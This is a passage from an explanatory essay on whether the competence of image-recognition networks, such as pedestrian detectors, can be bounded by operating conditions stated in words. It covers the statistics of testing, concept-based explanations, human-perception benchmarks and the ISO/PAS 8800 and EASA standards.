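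One of the conditions was useful for repairing a detector. Giving extra weight to training images of bicycles partly hidden by a person raised the detector's average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6. Further training on all the bicycle images, without the extra weight, raised it only to 28.6.

To get a clean test, Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the experts' slices with the correct answer. This removed every failure that the experts had not put into words, so the 90 per cent is not the share of failures that sentences can explain. The researchers acknowledge that the set of possible conditions in real use is open-ended and that automatically generated lists may be incomplete.

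Written records could add conditions that are hard to see in an image. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) uses reports and metadata to audit medical image classifiers, so it can look for weaknesses linked to conditions such as a patient's background or the angle of an X-ray.

All of these systems explain errors with a model that had no part in making them. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that such explanations may have little to do with the real cause. They work with concept bottleneck models, which predict only through named concepts. For each concept, they calculate how much setting its value to 0 or 1 would change the prediction. They use the most influential concepts to group the errors and describe each group by the concepts that define it. One such description is that a group of errors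 depends on the value for "dark skin".

This ties the description to a step the network actually takes. But the researchers assume that systematic errors must start with wrong concept values, and the final step can also go wrong when every concept value is right. The value for "dark skin" may also carry information about something else, a problem called leakage.

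## Can a learned system's competence be bounded by conditions people can state?

Finding conditions under which a network often fails doesn't show that it works everywhere else. After excluding heavy occlusion and long dark coats, an engineer still has to make some claim about the pedestrians who remain. Let D be a written condition, such as "daylight, dry road, urban street", and let e(x) be 1 if the network gets image x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The claim can then take two forms:

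- **Average claim:** E[e(x) | x in D] ≤ ε. Among the images that fit D, the error rate is at most some limit ε, such as 1 per cent.
- **No-failure claim:** e(x) = 0 for every x in D.

When the detector misses one of two adults on an approved street, the claim that it would not fail there is false, but the claim about its average performance could still be true.

### What testing can establish

If the true error rate within D is 1 per cent, the chance that the network gets 300 random images right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. An engineer who sees 300 correct answers out of 300 can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. The calculation holds however complicated the network is, provided the test images are a random sample of what the car will meet.

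The same 300 tests give almost no support to the no-failure claim. A network that fails on one image in 100,000 would pass all of them 99.7 per cent of the time. More tests lower the error rate we can rule out, but never to zero, because the number of possible photographs of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has more than seven million digits. To draw conclusions about untested images, an engineer needs to know something more about the network, such as that no pixel change smaller than a given size can alter its output. Researchers can sometimes prove this, but only for small changes to particular images, and nobody knows how to state "urban street" as a set of pixel changes.

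The average claim has a different weakness because it depends on the mix of images. Suppose 90 per cent of the pedestrians in D are in full view and the detector misses 0.5 per cent of them, while the other 10 per cent are partly hidden and it misses 5 per cent of those. The average is 0.95 per cent, just within the limit. If the car moves to a busier district where 40 per cent of pedestrians are partly hidden, the average rises to 2.3 per cent, even though the network hasn't changed and the car is still on a dry urban street in daylight.

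We can put an upper limit on the error rate if we know how far the mix of images can shift. If no kind of image becomes more than r times as common as it was in testing, the error rate can't rise to more than r times its old value. In the example r is 4, so the limit is 3.8 per cent. But someone has to measure how common each kind of image is. If pedestrians without the fine texture went from one in 100 to one in ten, records kept in ordinary words wouldn't show it.

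The limits Kůr and colleagues proved for concept lists have the same weakness, because they hold only on average over a chosen set of images.

### How much of the error a description explains

A description can help with an average claim even if it leaves most individual failures unexplained. To measure how much it leaves, we can split the variance of the errors. If d is the description of an image, then

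Var(e) = Var(E[e | d]) + E[Var(e | d)].

The first term measures how much the error rate differs between descriptions. The second measures how much errors vary among images with the same description. Since e is always 0 or 1, the total is ē(1 − ē), where ē is the overall error rate.

In the toy detector's test set, ē is 0.2, so the total variance is 0.16. The error rate is 83 per cent for the 12 patches with long dark coats and 11 per cent for the other 88. The part explained by coats is therefore 0.12 × (0.83 − 0.2)² + 0.88 × (0.11 − 0.2)², or about 0.055, which is 34 per cent of the total. The same calculation works for the best slices from real images:

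| Condition | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Share of all errors | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long dark coat (toy detector) | 83% | 11% | 50% | 34% |
| Wearing a hat and not bald (CelebA) | 44% | 3.6% | 38% | 14% |
| Largely occluded, against fully visible (KITTI) | 27% | 3% | 72% | 13% |

Largely occluded pedestrians account for most of the misses on KITTI, but the detector still finds most of these pedestrians, so occlusion explains only about an eighth of the variance. To explain all the variance, a description would have to sort images into groups where the detector is always right or always wrong.

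A trained network normally gives the same output every time for the same image, so the unexplained variance comes from differences between images that the description leaves out rather than from chance. Gannamaneni and colleagues found, for example, that error rates among images with the same attribute can depend on whether CLIP detected the attribute. We can't tell from the variance split whether the missing differences have names that nobody thought to include or have no names at all.

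### Adding more conditions

Adding attributes to make the groups more uniform quickly produces too many groups to test. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate in each combination is below 1 per cent, we need about 300 tests per combination without a failure, or about 315 million in all. CelebA has about one image for every five combinations.

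Even 315 million tests would be too few to show that the network meets the limit in every combination at once. If the true error rate were exactly 1 per cent everywhere, about 5 per cent of the combinations, more than 50,000, would pass by luck. To be 95 per cent confident that none passes by luck, we would need about 1,680 tests in each, or 1.8 billion in total. The network's true error rate would also have to be far below the limit. Even at 0.1 per cent, the network would fail at least one of 300 tests in about a quarter of the combinations.

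Many combinations are impossible or extremely rare, which helps a little. Assuming that failures depend on only one or two attributes at a time helps much more. Twenty attributes have 760 pairs of values, such as "night and raining", and each image contains 190 of them. If each pair appeared in a quarter of the images, 1,200 images would test every pair 300 times. But the failure rate for each pair is an average over about a quarter of a million combinations. A detector could fail every time a child in pale clothing crossed a wet road at dusk, and each pair of those attributes might still look safe.

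### Regions with no short description

Describing the region where a network is competent directly, instead of by listing, is impossible in general because there are far more possible regions than short descriptions. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations. The network may be competent or not in each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible regions of competence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰, or about 2²⁶⁶, texts of 20 words. Even if every text, including the nonsensical ones, described a different region, together they would cover only about one region in 2⁷⁵⁸.

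For ten attributes, 78-word texts would be long enough, since there are more of them than regions. But with 20 attributes, most regions would need a text of about 79,000 words, the length of a novel. People usually write operating conditions in a much more restricted form, as a list in which each attribute must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter. For ten attributes, such lists can express only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 regions.

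The argument is open to challenge because it counts every region equally. Most of the 2¹⁰²⁴ regions are random patchworks, in which a detector might work in rain at night, fail in rain at dusk and work again in rain at dawn. Training on real images is unlikely to produce such a patchwork. Suppose every attribute is a difficulty, such as darkness or blur, and adding a difficulty never turns failure into competence. The number of possible regions then falls to roughly 2²⁶², slightly fewer than the number of 20-word texts. Most of those texts are nonsense, but the argument no longer rules out short descriptions.

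Some evidence suggests that networks behave in this orderly way. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports tests of four object detectors on everyday photographs with increasingly severe artificial damage. For most kinds of damage, accuracy fell steadily as severity rose. If that is true of fog on a real road, "visibility above 200 metres" could be a sensible limit.

These curves are averages over thousands of photographs, though, so they support a short description of average behavior but don't show that individual failures follow the same pattern. In *Natural Jammers*, a small crop hardly changed the size of one group of failures but replaced many of its members.

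### Sets of concepts that guarantee a prediction

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (May 2026), Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues try to prove that certain concepts are enough for a prediction. They look for two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that, if kept, preserves the network's answer no matter which other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the answer. For one photograph of a ship, keeping "harbour" was enough to preserve the answer "ship".

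To erase a concept, they fit a linear map from the network's activity to the list of numbers CLIP uses to represent an image, and another map back. CLIP's text encoder gives each concept a direction in the space of these lists. They remove the list's component along the erased concept's direction, convert the result back into the network's activity, and check the network's output.

Let z be the activity for an image and k the network's answer. A set X is sufficient if

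head(erase(z, b)) = k for every b that keeps all of X,

where b records which concepts stay and "head" is the part of the network that turns activity into an answer. With 300 concepts and ten in X, there are 2²⁹⁰ choices of b, far too many to check. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never changes the answer away from k. They then need only one check, with everything outside X erased. Any other choice of b can be reached from there by restoring concepts one at a time, and by assumption no step changes the answer.

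They tested the assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one by one, to explanations they had already found. The answer stayed the same in 53 to 99 per cent of checks, depending on the network and the group of images. They take this as support for the assumption "in a probabilistic sense", which is reasonable at 99 per cent but not at 53. The result is closer to a claim about averages than to a proof. They prove that their contrastive explanations don't need the assumption, so those are better supported.

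For the groups of images the researchers studied, such as correctly classified cars, ten or fewer explanations were usually enough to cover every image. That suggests the list of reasons for a network's answers can be short. But they counted only images for which the network kept its answer when no concepts had been erased, so the figure leaves out images that the vocabulary couldn't handle at all. The answer can change even without erasure because one erasure method first rebuilds the network's activity from a few named concepts. For one type of network, this rebuilding alone changed so many answers that the researchers dropped the method. Some explanations are also strange, such as "fairy", which was among the most widely applicable for farmland in satellite images.

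The researchers' own erasure method is also a weak way of bounding competence, because it changes only the part of the activity that lies along the directions of named concepts. CLIP's lists have at least 512 numbers and the vocabularies had 150 to 300 concepts, so part of the activity always stays in place. Suppose we used the method on the toy pedestrian detector with a vocabulary that includes "upright outline" but has no word for the fine texture. If we took a pedestrian the detector had found, kept the outline and erased every other named concept, the texture would still be there and the detector would still report a pedestrian. We would conclude that an upright outline is sufficient, even though half of the patches in the test set have an upright outline and get no report.

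### If a person can still see it

Another approach avoids describing the network's features and refers to human perception instead. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the network's either. They measure the size of a change by

Δ = 1 − VIF,

where VIF is an existing measure of how much of the original picture's visual information survives. They set Δ to 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the picture.

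To find out how much change people tolerate, they showed about 2,000 people photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. The photographs had eight kinds of alteration, including frost, blur and noise. For each kind, the researchers found the value of Δ at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. For frost on ImageNet photographs it was 0.84. The network then has to meet two requirements:

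- Its accuracy on images altered by up to that amount must be at least as high as on the originals.
- It must keep its original answer as often as it does when the alteration is minimal. (This has its own limit, 0.91 for frost, and needs no correct labels.)

None of 13 networks met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, partly because the test was very strict. With noise, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 99.53 to 99.08 per cent. To pass, a network's drop in accuracy plus 1.645 times the standard deviation of that drop had to be zero or less. The standard deviation here was 0.61 points, so even a perfect score on the noisy images would have failed. Other drops were too large to be explained by the strictness of the test. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of one network trained with a form of adversarial training fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent when the contrast changed by amounts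 that people tolerate.

The advantage of this approach is that it can expose reliance on a pattern nobody has named. A slight blur would remove the fine texture the toy detector relies on but leave the pedestrians easy for people to see. The detector would stop reporting any pedestrians, and its accuracy on the 100 patches would fall from 80 to 50 per cent. An engineer would learn that it depended on some kind of fine detail, but not which kind.

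Hu and colleagues' requirements are still claims about averages. They also compare a network with its own performance on unaltered images, so a detector that missed ten pedestrians in clear photographs could meet the requirements while still missing them in altered ones. The limits have to be measured again for each collection of images. The limit for frost was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures. Δ compares an altered image with its original, which a car on the road doesn't have, so the car can't use Δ to tell when conditions have become too bad.

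A later study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), tested the full range of visible change and found a larger gap between people and networks than earlier tests had, especially for blur. It also found that tests covering only part of the range can give biased results.

### Conditions with no everyday name

A condition doesn't need a name if a program can check it. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, work at the German Aerospace Center and compute an operating domain from recorded data instead of asking experts to write one. Each record is a point xᵢ whose coordinates are measurements such as speed or altitude. Around each point they place a smooth hump, αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance.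 They combine the humps into a single value:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x))…

If a new situation has a value of 0.5 from one recorded point and 0.4 from another, its combined value is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The situation is inside the domain if its combined value exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set using data they held back. If a situation known to lie outside the domain exceeds the threshold, the program narrows the nearest humps until the situation no longer does.

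The resulting boundary can have a shape that no list of ranges could express. Experts might allow a range of speeds and a range of altitudes without noticing that some combinations never occur. Although every measurement has a name, the boundary can be described only by the formula and the data. A regulator could check whether a given flight was inside it, but could not read it and object to part of it. The boundary shows where the data lie, but doesn't by itself show that the system performs well there.

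For images, the coordinates would have to include properties of the pixels or of the network's own activity. If engineers could measure the toy detector's texture, they could have the car slow down whenever it saw an upright outline without the texture. This would protect all ten pedestrians the detector misses, but the car would also slow for 40 lamp posts. The engineers would need to know about the texture, or use a second learned network to recognise unfamiliar images. Christensen and colleagues decided against learned detectors because each would need its own operating domain. We would also have to ask under what conditions the second network works, which is the original question again.

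The remaining option is to train the network not to use unnamed patterns. Adversarial training partly does this, but it reduces accuracy, and the resulting robust networks still sort some images by criteria that people don't share. A manufacturer might accept a less accurate detector if its failures were easier to predict, but nobody seems to have tested whether named conditions explain more of the variance in a robust network's errors than in a standard one's.

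### What the standards ask for

The main guidance for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. Its introduction acknowledges that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" on what makes the remaining risk acceptably low, so manufacturers have to build an assurance argument for each project. One clause covers refining the definition of the input space, the range of inputs the system may receive. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) equates the input space with the ODD and reports that, under ISO/PAS 8800, a complete dataset has to cover this space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data.

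How a manufacturer should show that it has covered the space is much less clear. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 sets out what manufacturers must achieve but not how to verify or quantify it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) adds that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. Those targets are averages, so they depend on the mix of images. More detail may come from a new series of full international standards. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, which will cover definitions and concepts.

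The descriptions used in aviation are more specific. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, distinguishes the operational domain of a whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component inside it. Christensen and colleagues explain that an ODD lists parameters with their permitted ranges and also describes how the parameters depend on one another. For example, an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. Describing these dependencies would rule out some combinations that a plain list of attributes allows. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to define either domain or trace one to the other.

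EASA has since proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

### Beyond vision

The arithmetic in this section also applies to language models. Far more questions fit the condition "medical questions from adults, asked in English" than anyone could test. A model might answer one phrasing correctly and another wrongly, just as the detector finds one adult and misses the other. Although the input is already in words, the short description still leaves out most of it. The terminology is also unsettled. A proposal for a new standard, published by BSI, lists "operational domain", "design envelope" and "context of use" among several terms in AI standards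 that risk being confused.

The difficulty is much smaller for systems with few inputs. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. If such a unit received only five readings, such as temperature and engine speed, people could name them all. Engineers could state its operating conditions in terms people understand, as ranges of those readings, and, for a small enough network, use software to prove that no combination within the ranges produces a dangerous output. A camera image supplies millions of inputs, none of which means anything to a person on its own.

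Hu and colleagues' approach, by contrast, becomes harder to use as systems take on tasks that people can't do. For example, people can't tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, so there is no human limit to apply to a network that can.

### Are human drivers a fair comparison?

Nobody can fully describe what a human driver's visual system responds to, but countries license drivers anyway. Drivers sometimes look straight at a motorcycle, pull out in front of it, and can't explain why they didn't see it. A driving test is also far too short to establish a low error rate. Even if a candidate dealt correctly with 300 hazards, the calculation at the start of this section would show only that the candidate fails on fewer than one hazard in 100. So it would be unfair to require a complete description of a network's features before letting it drive.

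But a licence also depends on what the examiner can assume, which is that a candidate's eyes and brain work much like those of millions of other drivers, whose accidents have been recorded for decades. Words such as "dusk", "glare" and "fog" help describe the limits of human drivers partly because people noticed that they saw badly in those conditions. There is less reason to expect the same words to describe the limits of a network, which may respond to patterns that people can't see.

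A network can build up a record of its own, and a large fleet would do so quickly. That record is evidence of how well the network performs on average on the roads the fleet has used. It is weaker evidence after an update, since retraining can change which images the network gets right. Cars that use the same network also share its errors. One driver may tend to overlook people in pale raincoats, but other drivers will usually see them. If a detector overlooks them, so does every car that uses it, and a pedestrian in a pale raincoat may face the same failure at every crossing.
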